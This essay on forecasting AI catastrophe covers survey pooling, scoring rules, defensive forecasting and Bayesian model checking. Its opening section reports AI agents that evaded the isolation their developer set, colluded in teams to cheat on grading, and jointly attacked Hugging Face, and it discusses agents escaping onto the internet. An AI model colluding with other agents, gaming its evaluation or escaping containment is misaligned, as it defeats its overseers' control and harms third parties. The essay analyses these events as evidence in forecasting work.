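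The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate and formed teams to cheat, and 700 of them attacked Hugging Face together. Cotra took part in an independent investigation by METR and the safety group Redwood Research. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) admits that her first guess, that a few agents had escaped separately, was far off.

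Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, writes for Epoch AI that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already led its staff to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack. People who had followed those results should have changed their minds only because of what the agents did with their skill, not because of the skill itself.

Both sides can claim some success on that. Yudkowsky and Soares had written that AIs would end up with different aims from the ones their developers wanted. But Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, in which an AI games the measure used to grade it, as one of the most plausible future risks, and agents that team up to cheat are a large-scale case of it. The book also describes the safe period as one in which an AI cannot escape onto the internet and improve itself. These agents did get onto the internet, and people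 survived and could investigate. That fits a gradual transition slightly better than a single threshold.

The theory that AI agents reliably do what their developers intend lost the most probability, but neither side holds it. The table shows how this can matter, using invented probabilities for three theories. Its last two columns assume that OpenAI had restricted the agents poorly, which makes an attack more likely under every theory.

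| Theory | Credence before | Chance of attack, well restricted | Credence after | Chance of attack, badly restricted | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims go wrong and people cannot correct them | 20% | 30% | 41% | 60% | 30% |
| Aims go wrong but people can correct them | 40% | 20% | 54% | 50% | 50% |
| Agents reliably do as intended | 40% | 2% | 5% | 20% | 20% |

With good restrictions, the most pessimistic theory doubles its share of the probability, although its likelihood ratio against the second theory is only 1.5. Nearly all of the gain comes from the third theory's share. Someone who had already ruled out the third theory would have raised the probability of the most pessimistic one from 33% to 43%.

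How well OpenAI restricted its agents is therefore important. Ortutay (2026) reports in *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* that industry critics attribute many of the year's incidents to lapses in the companies' security. Higgins (2026) goes further in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, saying that the agents were not cheating or hacking but following a logical path that nobody had properly closed off. Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them worked together once they could. Cotra, who helped to investigate, is the better source on that point.

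The wording used to describe evidence can also presuppose a conclusion. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as three "secret AI civilizations" that rose and fell one after another, and Yudkowsky and colleagues repeat the phrase. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, approvingly quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who called Patel's account dangerously misleading but agreed that the agents did unexpectedly bad things. Someone who updates on "a civilisation took over part of OpenAI" will apply a larger likelihood ratio than someone who updates on "agents shared a way to cheat", though both phrases describe the same events.

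The economist Joshua Gans had been on the optimistic side and had argued that society should wait for evidence of harm before slowing AI down. In *It's worse*, Gans (2026) says that the evidence has come, much faster than he imagined, and that he has to update. To his credit, he had said beforehand what would change his mind. But under the averaging rule, whether a large change is legitimate also depends on how probable he had thought such evidence was. Someone whose estimate was 2%, who gave an incident like this a one in five chance and would go to 20% if it happened, should have been at 4% or more all along. If Gans thought it very unlikely, a large change now is legitimate.

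The non-canonical essay goes further, recommending that rival camps agree in advance on events that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on which way each event should move everyone's estimate. Its example is an AI that acquires $100 million of illicit computing resources by itself. The summer's incidents suggest a similar test. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to observe and patch problems, so they could say how often they expect increasingly capable agents to escape over the next year. Yudkowsky and Soares could do the same. If no agents escaped, they might be safe or might be hiding something, so the two sides would also have to agree beforehand on how to interpret a year without escapes.

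Without such agreements, people tend to count whichever predictions came true. Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, argues that those who warned about AI have been right for ten years, and that the world is now five months ahead of their most frightening forecasts. But The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The forecasts Bregman refers to were about how fast AI would improve. Someone who thinks superintelligence will be safe could have made the same forecasts, so their success is good evidence about when it will arrive but much weaker evidence about what it will do.

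## Pooled estimates, and whether a forecasting record supports them

Individual writers can always point to whichever of their predictions came true, so some researchers prefer to collect many people's estimates in advance and combine them. A pooled figure depends less on one person's quirks, but it still depends on who is asked, how the questions are worded and which kind of average is used. Any of these can change the figure severalfold.

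### A survey of AI researchers

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those it invited. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The mean was about 16%, because a minority gave much higher figures.

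AI Impacts asked other randomly chosen respondents a narrower question about how likely the same outcome was to happen because people could not control advanced AI. Their median was 10%. An event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it, so the two groups' answers are inconsistent, though no individual contradicted themselves. Chance differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Mentioning loss of control may also have made the outcome seem more plausible by bringing a particular scenario to mind. A third version of the question added a 100-year deadline, and the median was 5% again.

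The wording of the questions about dates mattered even more. The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When AI Impacts asked about machines that could fully take over every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second milestone should come 69 years after the first. The first date was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022. AI researchers know a lot about AI, but answers this sensitive to wording probably don't reflect settled beliefs.

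### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped to found, tried to get more careful answers by giving people time to think, rewards for accuracy and opponents to argue with. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people from June to October 2022, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some participants were experts on particular dangers, such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term questions.

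*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for all causes combined. The experts gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of extinction. The superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. The two groups differed most about AI. According to the Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the experts' median for extinction caused by AI was 3%, eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

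*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely moved either side, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Karger and colleagues would find this puzzling if the participants were Bayesians sifting through evidence, but less puzzling if people look for support for what they already believe, especially about events so distant that nobody will ever show them to be wrong. A more charitable explanation for some of the lack of movement is that an argument someone has already taken into account has a likelihood ratio of 1 when they hear it again.

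The Institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, the worried participants gave a 20% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring their views closer. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. But the two groups were closer on the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, which the worried participants put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. So a good part of their disagreement seems to be about how soon AI will become dangerous.

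### Checking the tournament's short-range forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They concerned bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38.

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. According to the Longterm Wiki, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the AI results that occurred, and superforecasters 9.7%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

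This is some reason to prefer the experts' view of how fast AI will improve, but a weaker reason to prefer their 3% estimate for extinction, because a forecaster can misjudge the speed of progress and still be right about the danger. Superforecasters who gave 0.38% because they thought superintelligence was far off should raise their estimate, but those who expected it soon and thought it would be safe have learned little. The AI results also count for less than the same number of independent successes, because faster progress made all of them more likely.

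### Experts and AI forecasters in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In May and June 2026, it asked the panel for the chance of an AI catastrophe under different assumptions about progress. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

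In September the Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which AI systems make the forecasts. It uses four leading models, which at launch were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The system runs weekly and reports the median of the four forecasts.

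The table gives the chance that AI causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity (at least a tenth, in AIRO's case). AIRO's figures and the panel's overall figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, assuming slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
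| LEAP experts, assuming rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO's four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, and the medians could be treated as one person's credences, an overall figure of 2% by 2050 would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress. The rapid row is therefore more relevant for anyone who accepts the much shorter timelines published in November. The experts also gave their estimates before the Hugging Face attack, while AIRO's models produced theirs after it, which could account for part of the difference.

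AIRO also forecasts smaller harms, at several levels of severity. An event can reach a level, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in economic damage, through deaths or through equivalent illness or economic damage. Harford thinks forecasting smaller harms is useful because people can observe them and might learn something about larger risks.

The LEAP survey included a similar question, about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Experts gave it a 62% chance and superforecasters 70%. Both groups thought that, if such an event happens, there is a one-in-four chance it will happen by 2031. That implies chances of about 16% and 18% by that year, so people can check these forecasts fairly soon. But in 2022 superforecasters were less worried than experts about extinction, and here they are slightly more worried about a smaller disaster. Being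 right about the smaller disaster would therefore not show which group is right about extinction.

Checkable questions can also miss the event people care about. The panel gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign access to two Anthropic models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

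### Median, mean and average odds

When two groups disagree as much as those in *Roots of Disagreement*, their pooled estimate can be almost anything between their two estimates. Suppose each of 23 people gives an estimate of either 20% or 0.12%. The table shows how the pooled estimate changes when one person switches from one figure to the other.

| Pooling rule | 12 people at 20%, 11 at 0.12% | 11 people at 20%, 12 at 0.12% |
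|---|---|---|
| Median | 20% | 0.12% |
| Mean | 10.5% | 9.6% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.9% | 1.5% |

To get the last row, the forecaster turns each probability into odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the root:

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, which is what forecasters usually mean by averaging odds.

The median protects against a few extreme answers, but here one person switching groups changes it by a factor of 167, while the mean hardly changes. The mean is also the right choice for someone who thinks that one group is right but can't tell which, for the same reason that the ordinary average was right for Bates's simulated worlds.

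The geometric mean of the odds fits with Bayes' rule. Suppose one person estimates 20% and another 0.12%, and both then see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Their pooled estimate rises from 1.7% to 4.9%, whether they update before or after pooling. With the arithmetic mean, they get 21.6% if they update first and 25.1% if they pool first. But the geometric mean gives a lot of influence to anyone with an extremely low estimate. If the sceptic's estimate fell from 0.12% to 0.0012%, the arithmetic mean would barely change, while the geometric pool would fall by a factor of about ten.

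Every kind of average can be wrong when forecasters have seen different evidence. Suppose two people both start at 10%, and each sees a separate piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Each ends at 25%, so any average of their estimates is also 25%. But someone who had seen both pieces would multiply odds of 1 to 9 by 3 twice and reach even odds, or 50%. If the two people had read the same article instead, 25% would be correct. Researchers who know each other's work, or who have spent four months reading each other's arguments, are probably closer to this second case.

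The pooling rule matters less for AIRO. The four models' forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%. The median of 6% is the average of the middle two, so the mean is (1.5 + 6 + 6 + 7.5)/4, or about 5.3%. Pooling the odds gives about 4.5%. The closeness of the forecasts is not strong evidence that they are right, because two companies built all four models and trained them on much of the same human writing, so the models may have learned the same opinions about AI risk.

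### Calibration and scoring rules

Tetlock's tournaments made it possible to weight forecasters by their records. The usual tests of a record are calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and a scoring rule such as the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecasts p and the outcomes y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

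Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. As with the logarithmic score, forecasters get their best expected result by giving their honest probabilities.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, illustrate the difference between these tests with a place where it rains every other day. Three forecasters there might do as follows.

| Forecast for rainy days | Forecast for dry days | Calibration error | Variation within groups | Brier score |
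|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The Brier score is always the sum of the two columns before it. To calculate them, one groups the days that received the same forecast. The calibration error is the average squared gap between the forecast and the frequency of rain in its group. The variation, which Foster and Hart call the refinement score, is how much the weather differs among days in the same group.

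The forecaster who always gives 50% is perfectly calibrated but can't tell wet days from dry ones. The one who gives 75% on wet days and 25% on dry days is badly calibrated, but separates them perfectly and gets a much better Brier score. Foster and Hart conclude that expertise lies in telling the days apart, so people should judge experts by the Brier score instead of by calibration alone.

### From months to decades

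Harford remarks that waiting for the deadline is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the Institute's research director, compares tracking beliefs about existential risk with tracking economists' expectations of inflation, which surveys have done since the 1960s. The comparison works for recording how opinions change but not for testing whether they are right, because economists' expectations can be checked against new inflation figures and there will be no such figures for extinction.

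Very small probabilities are also hard to test, even when the events repeat. Suppose all 38 resolved questions in the tournament had been about independent events as unlikely as extinction by AI, and none had happened. The chance of none happening is 87% if each event has a probability of 0.38%, and 31% if each has a probability of 3%, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the superforecasters would be only 2.8. The real questions mostly concerned much more likely events, so they are even weaker evidence of whether a forecaster can tell 3% from 0.38%.

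In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), Sempere calls the fit between superforecasters and long-term questions "imperfect". Reading questions closely, looking up base rates and distrusting vivid stories should still help them avoid some mistakes. But part of their skill comes from practice with quick feedback, which they can't get on questions about the end of the world.

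General forecasting skill also seems to work badly on AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. So even over a period of months, superforecasters did worse than company leaders, who have an obvious interest in sounding optimistic. This makes it hard to justify trusting superforecasters about AI because of their success with elections and wars, though it doesn't make the leaders reliable about catastrophe.

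### Alexander's agenda for AI forecasters

AI systems may make it easier to find the limits of forecasting skill, because researchers can ask them thousands of questions at little cost. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the best AI forecasters are now statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on ForecastBench, the Institute's test. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but wrote a year earlier that such systems couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

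In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) proposes measuring how this success declines as the questions become less ordinary. He starts with conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win an election. AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and were working on a better test.

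Causal questions are harder. If people vote for the Democrats because the economy is already bad, then a Democratic victory predicts a bad economy without causing it. Forecasts of AI risk have the same problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is dangerous. If it is, the risk of catastrophe is 30%, but drops to 20% if governments pause development. If AI is safe, there is no risk. Suppose also that governments have a 50% chance of pausing if AI is dangerous and a 10% chance if it is safe. An accurate conditional forecast then gives an 11% risk of catastrophe with a pause and 3.7% without one, even though a pause reduces the risk if AI is dangerous.

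An AI forecaster could deal with this by considering more variables, such as how dangerous AI already looks when governments decide. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but not for an AI. To test the results, the Institute is using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to see what the change causes, which they can't do with history.

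Alexander next asks whether AI can forecast AI progress. He writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, within the year, and it then did. Some experts told him that there may be nothing wrong with the forecasters, since events with a 5% probability sometimes happen and one unexpectedly fast year can make many forecasts fail together. That explanation becomes weaker each time the forecasters err in the same direction.

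A forecast of catastrophe combines most of these difficulties. It is usually conditional on someone building superintelligence, and it depends on what makes an AI safe or dangerous and on how AI progresses. It also concerns events further in the future than any that forecasters have a good record of predicting.

### Good calibration without knowledge

Mathematicians have a more basic objection to relying on forecasting records, which is that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about what produces the events. Foster and Vohra (1998) prove in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who randomizes can, in the long run, bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies, whatever outcomes an opponent picks.

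Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, show how this kind of result works with a very simple test. The forecaster only has to make the average forecast match the average outcome. They keep a running total S of the outcomes minus the forecasts so far. If S is above zero, past forecasts have been too low and the next forecast is 100%. Otherwise the next forecast is 0%. Here is the method at work on ten days of weather, with 1 for rain:

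| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Running total S | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

It rained on 60% of the days, and the average forecast was 50%. Each forecast repeats the previous day's weather, so after T days the two averages can't differ by more than 1/T. After a year, whatever the weather, they will be within 0.3 percentage points of each other.

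A short calculation shows why correcting errors works more generally. After day T,

S_T² = S_{T−1}² + 2S_{T−1}(y_T − p_T) + (y_T − p_T)²

The forecaster chooses p_T so that the middle term can't be positive. If S is above zero, for example, p_T is 1, so y_T − p_T is either 0 or −1. The last term is never more than 1, so S² grows by at most 1 a day. After T days, S is therefore at most √T in size, and the average error is at most 1/√T.

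These forecasts are useless, of course. It rained on three of the five days for which the forecast was 100%, and on three of the five for which it was 0%. The Brier score is 0.5, twice as bad as saying 50% every day. A forecaster who wants to be calibrated has to correct the errors at each level of forecast separately. For each possible forecast p, they can calculate

S(p) = Σ w(p, p_s) × (y_s − p_s)

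where the sum covers all past days s, and the weight w is larger the closer the past forecast p_s was to p. If S(p) is positive, forecasts near p have been too low. The forecaster looks for a p at which S(p) is zero. If S(p) is positive everywhere they choose 100%, and if it is negative everywhere they choose 0%.

For example, suppose the weight is 1 minus the distance between the two forecasts, and it rains every other day. On the first day there are no errors to correct, so the forecaster can start with any probability, say 50%.

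| Day | Forecast | Weather | Outcome minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Rain | +0.5 |
| 2 | 100% | Dry | −1 |
| 3 | 50% | Rain | +0.5 |
| 4 | 75% | Dry | −0.75 |

On day 2 the only past forecast was too low, so S(p) is positive everywhere and the forecaster says 100%. On day 4 the forecaster says 75% because it is equally far from the earlier forecasts of 50% and 100%, so all three past errors get the same weight, and +0.5, −1 and +0.5 add up to zero. The forecaster has used no meteorology and has not noticed that the weather alternates. Perdomo and Recht use a more refined weight, which guarantees that the average calibration error, measured in a way that groups similar forecasts together, is at most √(2/T). That limit is 14 percentage points after 100 days and 1.4 after 10,000.

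Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), who named the method in *Defensive Forecasting*, explain it in terms of bets. A sceptic announces how much they will stake at each possible forecast of rain, and the forecaster then picks a forecast, p. The sceptic wins S(p) × (y − p), where S(p) is the stake and y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. As long as the stake changes continuously with p, the forecaster can always stop the sceptic from making money. The forecaster picks a p at which the stake is zero. If there is no such p, the forecaster says 100% if the sceptic would always bet on rain, and 0% if the sceptic would always bet against it.

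An example from the statistician Philip Dawid shows why the smoothness matters. Suppose it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast below 50% is then too low, and every other forecast is too high. Foster and Vohra avoid this problem by choosing forecasts partly at random, so the weather can't depend on the exact forecast. Vovk and colleagues instead let the forecasts settle very near 50%, where measurements with limited precision can't distinguish forecasts just below 50% from those just above.

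Vovk and colleagues also compared their method with a version of Laplace's rule. The two gave almost the same forecasts on 1,000 random coin tosses. The researchers then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. Their method had no information about the cause of these changes, but it lowered its forecasts fairly quickly after the first change and later raised them again, pausing near 50% on the way up.

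### Forecasters who reason from causes

Recht (2026), in *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers*, concludes that being able to predict the future does not show that someone understands the world. He thinks the usual advice to superforecasters is largely bookkeeping: taking a base rate from a reference class, adjusting it when news comes in, and continuing to check calibration. In Bayesian terms, if people who understand a subject and people who only correct their errors are both likely to be well calibrated, then good calibration has a likelihood ratio near 1 and is little evidence of which kind a forecaster is.

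Recht extends this to scoring rules, but the guarantee is weaker. Nobody can guarantee a good Brier score against every sequence, because if the events are fair coin tosses, the best long-run score anyone can expect is about 0.25. But a bookkeeper can score nearly as well as the best of a group of experts. Perdomo and Recht give a method whose average Brier score after T questions is worse than that of the best of N experts by at most ln(N)/(2T). With 8 experts and 100 questions, that is about 0.01. The bookkeeper needs no knowledge of the subject, but is only guaranteed a good score if at least one of the experts has one.

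A forecaster who knows nothing about the data can pass calibration tests and many related ones, but this isn't true of every possible test. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) surveys results in which knowing the test is enough to pass it. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot reliably pass, but that someone who knows the true probabilities probably will.

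It also doesn't show that forecasters who reason from causes are wrong, or that they are really just tracking past results. An engineer who works out that a bridge will fail under a certain load may have the same calibration record as someone who only counts past collapses. But if somebody proposes a new kind of bridge, the engineer can still calculate whether it will fail, while the other person has no past errors on such bridges to correct.

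Extinction by superintelligence is like the new bridge in that there are no earlier outcomes to learn from. Defensive forecasting needs a stream of outcomes, and its first forecast can be anything, like the 50% in the example. A forecaster whose good record came only from correcting errors therefore has nothing useful to say about such an event. A forecaster who understands how AI systems acquire their aims might, but a record of calibrated forecasts about elections doesn't show that someone has this understanding.

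Alexander's proposed tests come closer to measuring this kind of understanding, provided that researchers ask about changes the AI has never seen and don't reveal the results during the test, because with enough feedback a bookkeeper could become calibrated on Freeciv too. Alexander sees no obvious reason why the loss of accuracy from ordinary to causal questions should differ between the game and the real world. One possible reason is that Freeciv has fixed rules, which a forecaster can learn from past games, whereas people disagree about what the rules will be once there is a superintelligence.

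## Why statisticians doubt that the estimates are induction

Some of the statisticians who use Bayes' rule most deny that it provides a logic of induction, meaning a general method for getting from particular observations to general truths. Andrew Gelman, a statistician and political scientist at Columbia University who helped to write a standard textbook of Bayesian data analysis, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, argue this in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010). They were writing about social science and not about AI, but their objection applies to any credence that someone defends by saying that Bayes' rule produced it. A forecaster without a relevant record can defend a p(doom) this way, by arguing that rational people learn from evidence by updating their credences, and that a carefully updated p(doom) is therefore the best inference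 anyone can draw.

### A posterior ranks only the hypotheses on the list

People use Bayes' rule to divide their belief among hypotheses they have already thought of. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI systems cheat on either 10% or 30% of tests of a certain kind, considers the two figures equally probable, and then sees 60 cheats in 100 tests. The likelihood ratio in favour of 30% is 3^60 × (7/9)^40, or about 10^24, so the forecaster should be practically certain of 30%. But if 30% were right, the chance of seeing 60 or more cheats would be less than one in a billion. Both hypotheses are almost certainly false, but the posterior doesn't show this because it only compares them with each other.

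Gelman and Shalizi explain that when every hypothesis on the list is false, more data moves belief towards whichever one predicts the data best. That hypothesis may still be very wrong about the quantity people care about, and if two predict the data equally well, belief can swing between them for ever. They write that for someone who learns only by Bayes' rule, the truth must be "always already partially believed before it can become known".

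Adding "something else" to the list of theories fixes this in the cheating example, but it is much harder for superintelligence. The true rate of cheating must lie between 0% and 100%, so the forecaster can spread some belief over the whole range. For superintelligence, Cotra sensibly gave 10% to the possibility that none of her biological anchors was high enough. But to update a catch-all like that on the year's news, a forecaster has to say how probable the news would be if every theory on the list were wrong. Nobody knows what a theory predicts before somebody has thought of it, and Gelman and Shalizi point out that the choice of this probability can change the posterior substantially.

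In their own work, Gelman and his colleagues learned by finding that their models were wrong. They wanted to know how income affected voting in each American state. Their first model allowed some states to be more Republican than others, but assumed that income mattered equally everywhere. When they plotted the survey answers against the model's curves, the two didn't match, so they let the effect of income vary by state. They found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election the second model failed as well, and they replaced it too, without ever calculating the probability that any of the models was true.

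### A posterior predictive check

Statisticians can look for such failures systematically. Suppose that AI systems set no records on some benchmark for ten months, and then set one in each of the next ten. A statistician models this as Laplace might have done, with the same unknown chance of a record every month. A posterior predictive check then has four steps:

1. Fit the model. Ten records in 20 months give a posterior for the monthly chance that is centred on 50%.
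2. Draw one value of the chance from that posterior, and use it to generate 20 imaginary months.
3. Repeat this many thousands of times, to see what kind of history the fitted model produces.
4. Pick a feature that matters and compare the real history with the imaginary ones. Here the feature is how often the series switches between months with a record and months without.

The imaginary histories switch about nine times on average, while the real one switches once. Only about 1 in 1,900 of the imaginary histories switch that rarely. So the model matches the total number of records exactly but gets their timing wrong. It also gives a 50% chance of a record next month, which hardly anyone who had seen the last ten months would accept.

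In symbols, if y is the real data, y_rep an imaginary data set and θ the unknown quantities in the model, the imaginary data come from

p(y_rep | y) = ∫ p(y_rep | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

Bayes' rule gives the last factor, the posterior. The comparison in step 4 is a different kind of reasoning, because the statistician can reject the model without having a replacement. Around 1900, physicists likewise knew from the orbit of Mercury and other puzzles that something was wrong with Newtonian physics, before anyone had worked out relativity or quantum mechanics.

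On this view the prior is one more assumption to test, and it need not express anybody's beliefs. Gelman and Shalizi report meeting Bayesian statisticians who had no interest in checking their models because, they said, the models were subjective and so could not and should not be tested. This is close to the defence that a p(doom) is "only my credence". But rationalists should respect the tradition Gelman and Shalizi prefer. The earlier writers they credit include I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, and the physicist E. T. Jaynes, a favourite of many rationalists, who showed that people may learn most when a model fails.

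### Looking for an equivalent check on catastrophe

Carlsmith's six premises can't generate imaginary data in this way. They give one number, the chance of a catastrophe by 2070, and the only observation to compare it with so far is that no catastrophe has happened. Almost any estimate passes that check. A risk of 1% a year from the start of 2023 would give humanity a 96% chance of avoiding catastrophe through the end of 2026, and a risk of 0.01% a year would give it a 99.96% chance.

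The models that predict arrival from past failures have the same problem. A forecaster who uses Laplace's rule and has seen 70 years without success can simulate 70-year runs from the posterior. About 50% of them contain no success. The figure is 84% with Davidson's preferred k of 300, and 94% with k = 1,000. The real record looks ordinary under all three models, although they give very different forecasts for the next decade.

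The philosopher Deborah Mayo's standard for evidence explains why these results are worth so little. A claim passes a severe test, in her sense, only if the test would probably have exposed any error in the claim. Humanity's survival to date would expose very few errors in anyone's p(doom). And if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that training would make a chatbot sound friendly whatever its goals, its friendliness doesn't severely test the claim that its goals are good.

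Mayo is not a Bayesian, but Gelman regards his own philosophy as close to hers. A reviewer in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) calls this intriguing, since Shalizi shares her dislike of Bayesianism, and adds that Gelman admits his philosophy is underdeveloped. A more orthodox Bayesian could reply that severity is just a likelihood ratio. If a claim has a 95% chance of passing a test when it is true and a 5% chance when it is false, passing multiplies its odds by 19. The two approaches largely agree when the alternatives to a claim can be specified, but differ when the alternatives are unknown, as they usually are with superintelligence.

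Forecasts of progress are easier to check, and some have failed. The AI Futures Model did badly in November, when its developers estimated a speedup that was very unlikely even under its most aggressive version. Gelman and Shalizi would want to know what was wrong with the model before relying on the few runs that matched that estimate.

Kokotajlo's 2021 story *What 2026 Looks Like* has had a more informative test. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that its technical forecasts held up. Kokotajlo predicted that chatbots would give way to models that write notes to themselves, and then to agents, and he expected the largest training run of 2024 to use about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Someone who thought progress would soon stall would have considered most of these predictions unlikely, so they were a fairly severe test of his picture of the technology. His forecasts about politics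 and culture mostly failed. Model checks are meant to find specific failures like this. This one matters for estimates of catastrophe because several of Carlsmith's steps depend on how governments and companies respond to danger.

Harford favours learning about large disasters from small ones, but a statistician who tried this would need a model that connects the two. Suppose, for illustration, that one AI accident a year kills at least 100 people, and that the frequency of accidents is inversely proportional to the number killed. Accidents that kill at least 800 million would then happen once in eight million years. The statistician could check this pattern thoroughly against accidents that kill hundreds or thousands. But people who fear superintelligence don't expect just a larger version of an ordinary accident, and the check wouldn't show whether the pattern still holds once AI can resist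 correction.

### Small worlds

In a 1954 book, the statistician L. J. Savage gave Bayesian decision theory its best-known axioms. He applied them to "small worlds", which are simplified problems where a person can list in advance everything that might happen and what each act would lead to. Savage thought no one could fully plan even a picnic this way. Gelman and Shalizi doubt that he and the theory's other founders meant it to apply outside such problems.

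A card game is a small world, and so was the Enigma machine, with its 336 wheel orders. The future of AI isn't, because most of what could happen depends on inventions and political decisions that nobody has thought of yet. Defenders can rightly answer that all planning treats a large world as if it were small. Engineers do this whenever they design a bridge, but they find out fairly soon when they have left out something important, and they add it to the next calculation.

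### What the proofs of rationality leave open

Cox's theorem and the Dutch book argument apply to beliefs about anything, so they may seem to justify more than this. In *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, Ernest Davis (2013), a computer scientist at New York University, accepts the proofs for the sake of argument and asks what they require in practice when people build reasoning programs or model human thought.

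The probability axioms put very few limits on how a person responds to evidence. With six pieces of evidence that might turn up, there are 64 combinations a person could have, from none to all six. The axioms allow any 64 probabilities for a given conclusion, one for each combination. Someone could put AI catastrophe at 1% after five warning signs and at 99% after the sixth, or the other way round, without violating the axioms.

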